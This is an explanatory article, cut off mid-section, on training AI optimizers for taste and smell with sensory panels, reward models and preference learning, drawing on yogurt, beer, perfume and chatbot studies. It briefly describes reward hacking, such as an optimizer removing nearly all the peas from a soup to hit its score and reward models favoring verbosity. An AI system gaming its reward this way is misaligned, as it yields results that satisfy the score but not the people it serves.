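# Training AI to Optimize Taste, Smell and Other Qualities It Cannot Perceive

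## What sensory panels do and why an AI system might need one

Sensory evaluation measures how people perceive products through sight, smell, taste, touch and hearing. Food companies have used it since the middle of the twentieth century to check that a product stays the same from batch to batch, to describe how it differs from a rival, and to find out which versions people like. The same methods can now guide AI software, which can propose recipes and perfumes faster than anyone can make them but relies on people to judge the results because it cannot taste or smell them.

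*Can AI Predict Deliciousness?*, an article from the Institute of Food Technologists, describes a project of this kind on plant-based yogurt. The researchers set targets for creaminess, tanginess, consistency and uniformity. An AI agent picked seven ingredients. A Bayesian optimization algorithm, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next few, then proposed three recipes. People made the yogurts, and a panel tasted and rated them. The researchers fed the ratings back into the algorithm, which proposed three more recipes.

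The software searched for quantities of seven yogurt ingredients that would bring a panel's ratings closer to the targets. It relied on data about the ingredient quantities and the panel's ratings because it could not taste the yogurt itself.

### What the software has and what it lacks

Success here depends on what people experience when they eat the yogurt. The software lacks perceptual access, which means it has correlates of that experience (recorded facts that tend to vary with it) but not the experience itself.

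A model can receive fairly rich data that correlate with taste. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems on predicting how tasters will rank plant-based foods, supplies ingredient lists, nutrition facts, estimated chemical composition and photographs. Only the photographs require anyone to make the food. Other projects add instrument readings such as acidity. All of these data leave something out. A model that predicts how creamy people find a yogurt can at best learn the average rating among yogurts with the same recorded data. Suppose two batches have the same data, but one fermented for longer and nobody recorded the time. The model has to give both the same score. Training on more ratings makes the average more accurate, but to tell the batches apart, someone has to record more about them or taste them.

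Having people taste every recipe would solve the problem, but it would be expensive. Thomas and colleagues put the cost of a 20-person university panel at about $2,100 and that of an outsourced consumer test at $18,000 to $85,000. At those prices, a developer can test only a handful of recipes and must guess about the rest. A model is appealing because it could make those guesses systematically.

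### From a rater's choice to a score

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, and a number called the reward measures how well each attempt went. Traditionally, a designer wrote the formula for that number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this often goes wrong because success is hard to define and a system can exploit errors in the formula, which is known as reward hacking. If a designer rewarded fat because it makes yogurt creamy, the system would keep adding fat until the product was close to margarine. Preference learning replaces the hand-written formula with one that a model learns from people's choices or ratings. The survey traces its modern form in reinforcement learning to two groups who introduced the idea independently in 2011.

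In a simple example, a rater tastes yogurts A and B and prefers B. The reward model, which gives any candidate a score, receives the two recipes and at first scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, the reverse of the rater's preference. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to raise B's score relative to A's, by an amount that depends on the mathematical model of choice in use. After many such corrections, from many raters and recipes, the model can score recipe C, which nobody has made. A second system then proposes recipes, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the second system toward the kinds of recipe that score well. Neither system needs to taste C. This is the method's attraction and also its main danger, because the second system is trained to get high scores, and a score is only a prediction of what people would choose.

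Developers of chatbots use the same arrangement under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard steps. Developers first train a language model on good example answers. People then rank or compare answers that the model produces, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Finally, the developers train the language model to raise the reward model's score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the statistical problem as inferring a hidden reward from human preferences that are noisy and may differ from person to person. Sensory scientists face the same problem, and their data have the same known weaknesses. A comparison may not show how strongly the rater felt, and one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6.

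Unlike a reward model for text, which receives the same words that the rater read, a reward model for yogurt receives a recipe rather than the yogurt that the rater tasted.

### Three kinds of sensory test

What a reward model learns depends on the questions people were asked, and sensory science uses three types. In *Example food*, a short introduction, the sensory consultant Stone (2018) treats them as suited to different purposes, with none more sensitive than the others.

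Discrimination tests measure whether people can perceive any difference between products. Suppose a company switches to a cheaper pea protein in its yogurt. In a triangle test, each taster gets three cups, two of one version and one of the other, and picks the odd one out. Someone who tastes no difference will still be right a third of the time, so 24 tasters would get about 8 correct answers by guessing. They would get 13 or more by guessing only about 3% of the time, so a result that high is good evidence that the switch is noticeable. A lower count doesn't prove that the two yogurts taste the same, since the panel may have been too small or too insensitive. Stone recommends 20 to 30 people, each repeating the test. A clear result still doesn't show what the difference is or whether anyone minds it.

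In a descriptive test, a small panel trained in a shared vocabulary describes a sample by rating the intensity of named attributes, such as bitterness or creaminess. In Stone's example, 12 people each rated the aroma and appearance of competing chardonnays four times, which gave 48 judgments per wine on each attribute. Stone considers 12 the best number of panelists and 10 the minimum. Training takes from 10 to 120 hours, depending on how complex the product is, according to *The Challenge of Measuring Sweet Taste in Food Ingredients and Products*. Panelists also learn to set aside their own preferences and report only what they perceive, as The Counter's *Can A.I. usher in a new era of hyper-personalized food?* describes.

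Affective tests measure how much people like a product. The raters are ordinary consumers and need no training. *Role of Sensory Evaluation in Consumer Acceptance of Plant-Based Meat Analogs* describes the usual version, in which organizers screen for people who use that sort of product and have more than 100 of them rate each sample on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". These scores are called hedonic ratings.

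The yogurt project's four targets were descriptive, so if the researchers had chosen the wrong ones, a recipe could hit all four and still disappoint the people who ate it.

The three families of methods have different origins. *Analysis of Sensory Properties in Foods* (Chambers, 2019) recounts that after the First World War, the US military realized soldiers were coming home malnourished, partly because army food was so bad that they refused to eat it. In 1936 Sylvia Cover published a paired test of meat tenderness, an early discrimination method. In the 1940s scientists in the army's Quartermaster Corps began to study which foods people would accept and how to measure acceptance, while the consulting firm Arthur D. Little promoted descriptive methods. Until then manufacturers had relied heavily on connoisseurs. According to the food historian Nadia Berenstein, cited in Issues in Science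 and Technology's *Future Tense Fiction*, scientists and home economists of the 1930s and 1940s were developing an alternative to the expert taster.

### The case that food has no cheap test

One objection is that a model of taste will never be good enough to be worth building. *The bottleneck to AI solving lab-grown meat will be taste*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a machine-learning researcher who has worked on food since 2022, makes this argument. Much of the life sciences advances by shrinking an experiment, running thousands of small copies and reading the results off an instrument, but the essay argues that none of this is possible with food.

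Food can't be shrunk, because texture depends on size, and a steak one millimetre thick doesn't have the texture of a normal steak. Instruments measure little that an eater would recognize. The standard texture machine compresses a sample twice and uses the resistance to calculate properties such as hardness, springiness and chewiness, but the essay reports that only hardness corresponds to anything people perceive. Chemistry is no better a guide, because ingredients change one another's effects. Food scientists call these matrix effects, and the essay's example is fish sauce, which has a different effect in a Thai curry than in a beer. Expectations also affect how people respond, so they may love or hate the same smell depending on whether the label says parmesan or vomit.

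The essay recommends giving up on digitizing taste and instead making many foods and asking many people what they think of them. It is also dismissive of sensory science, arguing that trained panels excel at keeping a product the same for decades but are little help in inventing a good one.

The essay overstates some of this. It claims that no instrument usefully measures taste or texture, but also accepts that acidity readings roughly track sourness, that viscosity tracks the thickness of liquids, and that the loudness of a crunch tracks crispness. It also gives no figures for the correlations it failed to find. Still, people who are much more hopeful about AI support its broad complaint. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Innovation* (Datta, Buehler and colleagues, 2025) says that instruments "offer precision without perceptual insight" and that panels remain the gold standard, though they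 are slow and expensive. It describes the algorithms as ready and the supply of good sensory data as the bottleneck.

### The case that recipes and old scores carry information

The opposing view is that composition and past panel results predict well enough to be useful, if imperfectly. The early evidence from language models was weak. *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (Thomas, Yee and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the ingredients and nutrition facts of two plant-based products and asked which one a panel had rated higher on qualities such as juiciness or overall satisfaction. Across 495 pairs, the best model was right 64 percent of the time. A crude rule that used only nutrients, such as ranking the product with more sodium as saltier, was right 67 percent of the time. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and *TasteBench* has since found above-chance accuracy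 with newer ones on a harder set of pairs.

*Predicting food taste with bound-driven optimization* (Tagkopoulos, Sfondilis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the taste of a cooked dish can be predicted from its ingredients. The researchers took 70 recipes that a trained panel had scored from 0 to 100 on five basic tastes, and predicted the scores by averaging the ingredients' taste scores in proportion to their weight. The predictions correlated with the panel's scores (about 0.65) but were far too low. For pea soup, the predicted saltiness was 2.8, while the panel's score was 44. Cooking explains much of the shortfall, because water boils off and leaves the salt behind, and heat creates savoury and sweet compounds that were not in the raw ingredients. Matrix effects are therefore real and large, but they are regular enough to model at least partly. When the researchers added eight simple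 features computed from the ingredient list, such as the share of protein or salt, the average error for the four tastes other than bitterness fell by half, from 14.7 points to 7.3, and the predicted saltiness of the soup rose to 30.5.

The same soup also shows what a score leaves out. An optimizer set to reduce its saltiness while preserving its savoury taste cut the peas from 24 percent of the recipe to 2 percent and added pork and oil, a change that counted as a success under the model's scoring.

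The best evidence against the essay comes from beer, because tasters tested a model's predictions. Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers and trained models to predict how much people liked them. The best type of model accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores from a public review site, but only 9 percent of the variation in liking scores from the study's own 16-person trained panel. One likely reason is that averaging over 180,000 reviews removes noise that remains in a small panel's scores. Another is that the reviewers are enthusiasts who mark down lagers and alcohol-free beers as a class, and a model can predict their scores well by learning that habit. The researchers then altered a blond beer and an alcohol-free one by adding compounds that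 the model had linked to high scores. Trained tasters significantly preferred the altered beers to the originals.

That is a success for instruments, provided there are enough of them, but the method has limits. It can't score a recipe until someone brews the beer. The model also never predicted that people would like a beer less as the concentration of a compound rose, even though ethyl acetate, one of the compounds it most strongly associated with liking, smells of nail polish in large amounts. Commercial beers rarely contain that much, so the training data didn't show that too much of it makes beer worse.

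Old panel data can also carry over to new products. In *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, Tac and Kuhl (2026) served six burgers, proposed by an AI system and refined by a chef, to 101 diners in a San Francisco restaurant. They fitted models that link what diners noticed, such as a good aftertaste or a tough texture, to how much they liked the burger. On an independent earlier survey, the models' average error was at most 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the link between perceived qualities and liking is fairly stable. People still have to taste the food, because the models' inputs were reports from people who had just eaten the burgers.

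The two camps are closer than the essay's tone implies. Soham Patnaik of the Food Intelligence Lab, who presented the yogurt work, told IFT's audience that the aim is to reduce the number of candidates before a panel meets, and nobody in the studies above proposes to sell a food that no one has tasted. The camps dispute how many candidates a model can safely discard before anyone tastes them, which depends on how accurately it scores foods unlike those it was trained on.

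Building a model that could do this takes roughly the following steps:

1. Define the quality, keeping what a sample is like apart from how much people like it.
2. Ask raters a question that gets at that quality.
3. Train the raters whose task requires it.
4. Correct for the different ways people use a scale.
5. Segment the raters where their tastes really differ.
6. Monitor them for drift, a change over time in how they judge the same sample.
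7. Compare trained raters with ordinary consumers.
8. Test the reward model against human judgments it has not met.
9. Optimize in rounds, with people judging each new batch.
10. Confirm that people can perceive the improvement the model predicted.

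## Separating what a sample is like from how much people like it

The yogurt project's panel rated creaminess. A high rating could mean that a yogurt was thick and smooth, or that the rater enjoyed it, because "creamy" is usually a compliment. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn a mix of the two. Sensory scientists avoid this problem by having a trained panel describe the sample and a separate group of consumers say whether they like it.

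### Why the people who describe don't judge

Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, calls matching the test to its purpose the central dogma of the field, and that purpose also determines who should take part. Members of a descriptive panel need normal senses but don't have to use the product. A liking test requires consumers who do use it, and nobody checks how sharp their senses are. The fragrance company Quest kept the two roles strictly separate. According to Perfumer & Flavorist (2016), its panel of 20 women did difference tests and descriptions but never rated liking, partly because they didn't represent a target group and partly because the company wanted them to have one unambiguous task.

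Training also changes how panelists taste. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, explain that consumers perceive a product as a whole, while trained panelists learn to judge each attribute independently. After months of this practice, a panelist no longer reacts to a yogurt as a shopper does.

The number of people matters too. If individual liking scores on the nine-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 12 people will typically miss the true average by about 0.6 points, and the average of 100 people by 0.2. That assumes the 12 are a random sample of buyers, which a screened panel is not.

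The other half of the rule, that consumers shouldn't describe samples, is weaker. Lawless argues that they lack a common vocabulary, so asking them about astringency (the drying, puckering feel of strong tea) makes little sense. Ares and Varela answer that consumers often do well as a group. In one study of vanilla milk desserts, most individual consumers couldn't use an intensity scale to show differences in texture, but their average scores showed the same differences that a trained panel found. A developer without a trained panel can therefore get usable descriptions from enough consumers, but there is no similar way to get usable liking scores from a dozen trained panelists.

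### Building the vocabulary

A descriptive panel needs words that mean the same thing to every member. *Development of a Sensory Flavor Lexicon for Mushrooms* (Chun, Chambers and Han, 2020) describes how one panel chose its words. Six panelists, each with 120 hours of training, took notes as they tasted a wide range of mushrooms. They then discussed their notes, agreed on terms, defined them and checked that no two covered the same flavor. For each term they looked for a reference standard, a food or chemical that shows what the word means, and scored the reference's strength from 0 to 15. The panel produced 27 attributes in four 90-minute sessions.

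Ten of the 27 are kinds of mustiness, such as dusty/papery, earthy/damp and old leather. Broth from fresh black trumpet mushrooms had a potato-like mustiness, while broth from dried ones tasted of dust, humus and old leather. A single score for "musty" would have hidden most of that difference.

Panels also remove words that are vague or that express liking. Lawless adds that a term should name one quality rather than a combination, and gives "creaminess" as an example to avoid. The peanut butter scorecard in the same book has 19 attributes, with separate entries for thickness, graininess and mouth-coating. Separate ratings would have helped the yogurt project, because an algorithm can't determine from "not creamy enough" whether to make a yogurt thicker or smoother.

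Reference standards define the intensity scale as well as the meaning of each word. On one widely used 15-point scale, a 2 percent sugar solution defines an intensity of 2. The same scale applies to every flavor and food, which makes it easier to pool data from different products. But mild foods bunch together at the bottom, as most of the mushrooms did. Chun and colleagues suggest using a product-specific scale when small differences matter.

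Finally, the panel leader tests whether panelists use the vocabulary consistently. Panelists score coded samples more than once without knowing which are repeats. Each panelist's scores for the same sample should be roughly the same each time and within an agreed distance of the other panelists' scores. If they aren't, the panelists need more training or the attribute needs a better definition.

### Shared words or private ones

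Most current descriptive methods are versions of Quantitative Descriptive Analysis (QDA), which Stone, Joel Sidel and colleagues introduced in 1974. Panelists agree on a list of attributes in their own everyday words. Each panelist then rates the samples independently, and statistical analysis separates differences between products from differences between panelists.

Free-choice profiling, which dates from 1984, doesn't require tasters to agree on a vocabulary. Each taster makes up a private list of words and scales. One person's "tangy" may be another's "sharp", so the ratings can't be averaged word by word. Analysts treat each taster's ratings as a map in which similar samples lie close together. Generalized Procrustes analysis then shifts, rotates and resizes the maps until they line up as closely as possible. It finds a scale factor s<sub>i</sub>, a rotation R<sub>i</sub> and a shift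 t<sub>i</sub> for each taster i, and a common map G, that minimize the sum over all tasters of ‖s<sub>i</sub>X<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub> + t<sub>i</sub> − G‖², where X<sub>i</sub> is taster i's table of ratings.

Free-choice profiling avoids most of the panel training and picks up words that a panel leader might never suggest. It is weaker as training data because the directions on the common map have no agreed names. A developer can see that two yogurts differ but has to guess from the private word lists what to change, and a new panel next year will produce a new map. QDA gives the same named columns each time, which a model needs if its data will accumulate over months. A sensible compromise is to let people describe samples freely at first and then settle on a fixed list of words.

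### A reward in two stages

The division of labor between panels suggests a way to build a reward model. Let x be a recipe. A first model, a(x), predicts the scores that a trained panel would give it: thickness 8, sourness 5 and so on. A function h then converts that profile into predicted liking, so the reward is

r(x) = h(a(x)).

The panel's ratings are used to train a. To fit h, developers have consumers taste some of the samples the panel has already described. The trade magazine Prepared Foods reports a common design in which developers make 10 to 15 formulas that vary in key attributes and have consumers taste them.

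People rarely want as much of an attribute as possible, so h usually needs a peak. Suppose that liking depends on sourness s according to h = 7.5 − 0.1(s − 5)². Liking is then 7.5 at a sourness of 5 and falls to 5.9 at a sourness of 9. A straight line fitted only to mild yogurts would lead an optimizer to keep increasing sourness. The beer model of Schreurs and colleagues similarly missed the point at which a pleasant compound becomes unpleasant.

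The alternative is one model that predicts liking directly from the recipe. It requires no trained panel or vocabulary, but 100 or more consumers must taste every recipe in its training data. With two stages, a dozen panelists can describe many recipes while consumers taste only a few. However, Ares and Varela point out that a trained panel is economical when a company needs it daily or monthly, but not when it needs a few tests a year.

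Fitting h is difficult with 12 formulas and 19 attributes. Even the simplest version of h, a weight for each attribute plus a constant, has 20 unknowns, and there are only 12 average liking scores to determine them. Recruiting more consumers makes each average more precise but doesn't increase the number of averages. Developers have to make more formulas, use fewer attributes or combine attributes that rise and fall together.

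Two stages make failures much easier to diagnose. Say the model predicts a sourness of 5 and a liking of 7.5, but consumers give the yogurt 5.9. The developer then has the trained panel score its sourness. If the panel says 9, then a was wrong and h was right, and the developer needs better data on what makes yogurt sour. If the panel also says 5, then either h is wrong or the yogurt differs in some way that the vocabulary doesn't cover. With a direct model, the developer would know only that the prediction was 1.6 points too high.

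Separating the two parts also helps when preferences change. If shoppers turn against sweet yogurt, it still tastes sweet, so the developer can keep a and refit h. The developer can do the same for a new market, or fit a separate h for each group with different tastes. The burger study by Tac and Kuhl offers some support for this approach, since its models linking what diners noticed to what they liked also worked on an earlier survey.

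The two-stage design loses anything the vocabulary leaves out. Two samples with the same profile get the same reward, however differently people feel about them. Ares and Varela give the example of two espressos made from the same coffee in different machines. A trained panel may find them equally bitter, while consumers find one far too bitter because its crema, the foam on top, changes how the coffee feels in the mouth. Panel leaders may pour the samples into a thermos to keep them uniform, which destroys the crema before the panel tastes it.

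Ares and Varela also warn about attributes that barely vary within a product category. Panels tend to drop them because they don't help to tell samples apart, but people may still insist on them. Omitting them is particularly dangerous with an optimizer, which can go outside the range of existing products. The pea soup that lost nearly all its peas is an example, because none of the scores covered pea flavor. A direct liking model has a better chance of detecting such losses, provided that its training data include some soups without peas. Developers can also combine the designs by training a small direct model on the errors of h(a(x)). If the recipe predicts those errors, the vocabulary is probably missing something.

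### The principal odor map

The best-known attempt at a(x) concerns smell. Smell is harder to model than taste because, as *A systematic review of data and models for predicting food flavor* explains, it has no equivalent of the five basic tastes. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules that two fragrance databases label with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". The network receives a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds and predicts which labels apply. Just before the prediction, it represents the molecule as 256 numbers, which are its coordinates on the odor map. Molecules with similar smells lie close together on this map even if their structures differ.

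To test the model on molecules outside its training data, the researchers trained a panel of at least 15 people to describe smells using 55 words. People in earlier studies had confused "musty", like a wet basement, with "musky", like a perfume. Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* (2023) describes how the researchers addressed this by using a kit of reference odors to teach panelists which smell went with each word. Candidates joined the panel only if they labeled 20 common odorants sensibly and were reasonably consistent when they repeated the test. The panelists then smelled 400 new odorants twice each, chose the words that applied and rated how well each one fit from 1 to 5.

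The researchers dropped 77 of the odorants, mostly because they smelled too faint or contained impurities. For 53 percent of the remaining 323, the model's description was closer to the panel's average than the median panelist's was. For an older kind of model, the figure was 41 percent. The Monell Center's press release says that the model beat "any single panelist", which the comparison doesn't support. The model matched a typical panelist, which is still impressive given that the panelists could smell the samples and the model had only the structural formula. The comparison also favored the model somewhat, because the target was an average and a panelist who accurately reported an unusual perception was counted as wrong.

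Musk was the only word for which the model fell outside the range of the human raters. At least five different families of molecules smell musky, so there is no single structure to learn. The panelists also agreed poorly on musk, even though they had the kits.

Some of the apparent errors came from the samples. Lee and colleagues chemically analyzed 50 of them, including many on which the panel and the model disagreed, and found that a contaminant caused the smell in 15. The panel called one sample buttery because it contained traces of diacetyl, which is known for its buttery smell. The model had predicted the smell of the molecule on the label, but people were smelling the contaminant. Training a(x) on recipes carries the same risk when a kitchen departs from the recipe.

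The map ignores concentration, which can change both the strength and the character of a smell, and it predicts only the average person's perception. It also contains no information about liking, so a perfumer could use it as *a*, but would still need consumers to supply *h*.

### From single molecules to mixtures

Perfumes and foods contain dozens or hundreds of odorous molecules, so a useful model has to handle mixtures. *From Molecules to Mixtures* (2025) extended the odor map by learning how much weight to give each component, and used the result to predict how similar two mixtures smell. A larger test came from a public competition, the DREAM Olfactory Mixtures Prediction Challenge, whose results Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues described first in December 2025 and then in their final paper, *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (2026).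 Twenty-six teams competed to build models from 507 pairs of mixtures whose similarity people had judged, and 19 submitted final predictions for 46 hidden pairs. Four teams tied for first place.

The organizers averaged the predictions of the six best models, and the result had a correlation of 0.57 with the human judgments. When they retrained the models using only predicted odor descriptors, such as "fruity" or "green", the correlation rose to 0.61, compared with 0.41 when they used everything except the descriptors. On 50 new pairs, the descriptor-only version reached 0.54, while the version without descriptors did little better than chance. People's own judgments correlated at 0.74 between two sessions, so there was still room to improve.

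This is good evidence for using named attributes as an intermediate step. The descriptors came from models of single molecules, yet they captured the similarity of mixtures better than raw chemical features did. The result may depend on the small amount of data, since a compact set of features helps most when examples are scarce. The test was also small, with 46 pairs, and it measured similarity, not liking. An attribute that hardly affects how similar two perfumes smell could still make people dislike one of them.

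The attributes of a mixture may follow from those of its parts more simply than researchers expected. Mainland (2026), in *Predicting Odor Mixture Character from Chemical Structure*, reports that a trained panel rated 432 mixtures of 144 odorants, and that averaging the components' profiles explained nearly all of them. For 18 of 24 foods, mixtures designed by this rule matched the food's aroma better than published reconstructions based on chemical analysis. Averaging had failed badly for the cooked dishes of Tagkopoulos and colleagues, but cooking changes the ingredients, while blending odorants mostly doesn't. For a mixture's strength rather than its character, *A quantitative framework for predicting odor intensity across molecule and mixtures* notes that adding up the components' intensities and taking the strongest one both give too high a figure.

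*olBlend* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger possible role for interactions between components. Its system predicts the descriptors of two-molecule blends by averaging the predictions for the parts and adding a learned correction. Averaging alone scored 0.828 and the correction raised this to 0.867, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a blend with a given descriptor above one without it. The gain may be weak evidence about how odors interact, because the single-molecule model had no prediction for 14 of the 74 descriptors. For those 14, averaging used a constant and could do no better than chance. If the corrected model scored about 0.71 on them and only equaled averaging on the other 60, that would account for the whole improvement.

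olBlend also shows what h looks like when someone writes it by hand. A user asks for a smell, such as freshly baked strawberry cream cake. A language model sorts descriptors into those that define the smell (strawberry, creamy), those that belong in the background (sweet) and those that would spoil it (fishy). The system then scores 4,005 candidates, which are 89 odorants and every possible pair of them, by

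r = L + 0.3A + X − O.

L is the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities of the defining descriptors, and A is the same average for the background descriptors. X is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the spoiling descriptors are absent. O is a penalty for unrequested descriptors, which is smaller for those that usually accompany the requested ones, as fruitiness accompanies strawberry. Because of the logarithms, a blend that smells strongly of strawberry but not at all of cream scores badly.

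The scoring formula measures how well a blend fits a description, not how much people like it, and no consumer data went into its weights. Jin and colleagues mixed five of the selected blends, including one for "white rose after the rain", but they compared olBlend with competing methods using the model's own predicted profiles. A panel would have to test whether people recognize the rose.

### Attribute scores for chatbots

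Developers of language models face the same choice between one overall preference and separate attributes. HelpSteer2, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia released in 2024, contains about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model learns to predict the five scores, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If raters tend to pick longer answers, a model trained on overall preference learns to reward length, and this common problem can't be detected from its single score. With separate scores, developers can counter it by giving verbosity a negative weight.

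HelpSteer2 scores attributes separately, but by the standards of sensory science it does not separate describing an answer from liking it. Helpfulness is close to an overall verdict, and the same people gave all five scores, so a rater who likes an answer may also give it a higher score for coherence. In a stricter design, trained raters would score coherence and verbosity against reference answers, and the people who asked the questions would score helpfulness.

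*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to h(a(x)). Its model predicts 19 attribute scores, and a second network, trained on people's choices between answers, weights them according to the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a poem. Many of the scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers had to subtract that shared part before combining them. A descriptive panel would call those attributes redundant and try to define them more sharply.

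Some newer systems write a new vocabulary for each task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own checklist of what a good answer should contain, and a language model judges answers against it. The researchers tried both adding up the judge's verdicts on each item with fixed weights and asking the judge for one score based on the whole checklist. The single score worked better, which suggests that a fixed sum is too crude an h when an answer's merits depend on one another.

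Saving money is a weaker reason to add a descriptive stage for text than for food. Comparing two answers costs far less than making and tasting two yogurts, so developers can often collect enough overall preferences to train a direct model. The stronger reason for text is diagnosis, because a developer who sees verbosity rise while correctness stays flat knows what the optimizer is exploiting.

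## Choosing the question that raters answer

Whether a panel is describing yogurts or judging them, its raters can score one sample, choose between two or rank several. The format determines what a reward model can learn and how many samples each person has to taste, which matters because tasters tire. *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings* (Yoon, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the usual advice is five or six samples per laboratory session, although one earlier study found no ill effects with 12.

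| Format | What the answer shows | Samples and effort | Common bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired choice | Which of two samples a person prefers, or which has more of an attribute | Two samples per answer | Favoring one position; guesses look like preferences |
| Paired choice with "no difference" | The same, plus which pairs are too close to call | Two samples per answer | Some people choose the middle option far more readily than others |
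| Ranking | The order of several samples, but not the gaps between them | One cup per sample, plus retasting | Poor memory for the samples in the middle |
| Intensity scale | How strong each named attribute is | One sample for many attributes, after long training | Liking affects the scores |
| Nine-point hedonic scale | How much people like each sample | One sample per answer, but many consumers | Personal habits, such as avoiding the ends of the scale |
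| Similarity to a target | How close a sample comes to a reference product | The reference plus one or two samples | People attend to different aspects of the product |

### Scores, pairs and rankings

Scales make the best use of samples, because a taster who can manage six yogurts can give six scores but judge only three separate pairs. But pairs are easier to judge. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) point out in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that people need careful training to know what deserves a given score, and even then they use the scale differently from one another and from day to day. Statistical correction can remove part of that variation, but a paired choice avoids the problem. *Age group determines the acceptability of protein derived off-flavour* used seven pairs of drinks, each with a plain sample and one containing an off-flavor,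 and raised the dose from pair to pair. It used pairs partly because older adults find them simple.

Comparing items in pairs can also reveal differences that rating them on a scale hides. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a test in which a language model, GPT-5, judged 7,000 pairs of answers. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 60 percent of the pairs tied. When it compared the two answers directly, only 4 percent tied, and the study's measure of correct decisions rose from 60.5 to 80.6 percent. The frequent ties in the separate scores probably occurred because the model used only about 20 distinct values.

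A paired choice doesn't show whether either sample is any good. In *Implicit and Explicit Consumer Perceptions of Cashews*, 80 consumers scored two brands on the nine-point scale and chose between them. The brand with the higher overall liking score also won the paired test, by 52 votes to 28. The vote would have looked the same if everyone had disliked both brands. For this reason, *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes* used a paired test only alongside a scale of smiling and frowning faces. A reward model trained only on pairs has the same limitation. Adding 10 points to every score leaves its predicted choices unchanged, so a high score doesn't mean that a yogurt is good enough to sell.

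Asking for several scores at once doesn't always produce more information. In *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability* (Torrico, Jirangrat and colleagues, 2018), 540 people rated three grape juices for color, taste and overall liking. The scores for taste and overall liking had a correlation of 0.96, so one of the two questions was nearly redundant. Part of that correlation exists because taste matters a lot in a juice, but people also tend to let one strong impression affect all their answers, which psychologists call the halo effect.

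Ranking yields more comparisons per cup. Someone who ranks four yogurts has in effect judged six pairs. But the six judgments aren't independent, since one unrepresentative taste of yogurt A affects all three pairs that include it. Analysts who treat them as six separate votes will be too confident in the result. In early work on RLHF for language models, people chose among four answers, and later projects moved to pairs, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) recount in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*.

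Asking raters to judge similarity to a target suits products that imitate something, such as a plant-based yogurt meant to pass for a dairy one. The taster tries the dairy yogurt and two candidates, then says which candidate is closer. The answer doesn't show how the losing candidate differs from the target, so a developer can't tell whether it was too sour or too bland. It also doesn't show whether people like the target.

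### From choices to distances

People who taste the same two yogurts twice don't always choose the same one. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two samples are. In the simplest version of his model, each sample has a true value, and each tasting produces a perceived value equal to the true value plus random noise. The noise follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, for every sample. The taster chooses the sample with the higher perceived value.

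Let Δ be the true value of A minus the true value of B. The perceived difference is Δ on average. Its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², because both tastings add noise, so its standard deviation is √2σ. The taster chooses A when the perceived difference is above zero, which happens with probability

P(A over B) = Φ(Δ/(√2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the samples are equal, this is Φ(0), or 50 percent.

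The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the true gap from the share of choices. Suppose raters choose A 70 percent of the time. Since Φ(0.524) = 0.70, Δ is 0.524 × 1.414σ, or about 0.74σ, which is roughly three-quarters of the noise in a single tasting. With more than two samples, analysts estimate the true values by finding the set that makes all the observed choices most probable.

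The method fails when everyone agrees, because if all 30 tasters choose A, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that estimates become unreliable once one sample wins more than about 91 percent of the time. Developers should therefore mostly compare samples that are similar enough that people disagree about which to choose.

Reward models usually rely on a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve:

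P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Here r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the scores that the reward model gives to A and B. A 70 percent preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85 in these units. The two curves have almost the same shape, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider the choice between them a matter of personal preference.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard training method, which adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An untrained model scored the yogurts at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, although the rater preferred B. Those scores gave B's win a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>0.2</sup>), or 45 percent. Training shifts the scores in B's favor, and the adjustment is proportional to the shortfall, 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. If B had already been 3 points ahead, its win would have had a probability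 of 95 percent, and the shortfall would have been only 0.05. The choices that the model scored as least likely therefore change it most, even when the rater made them by mistake.

### When raters see no difference

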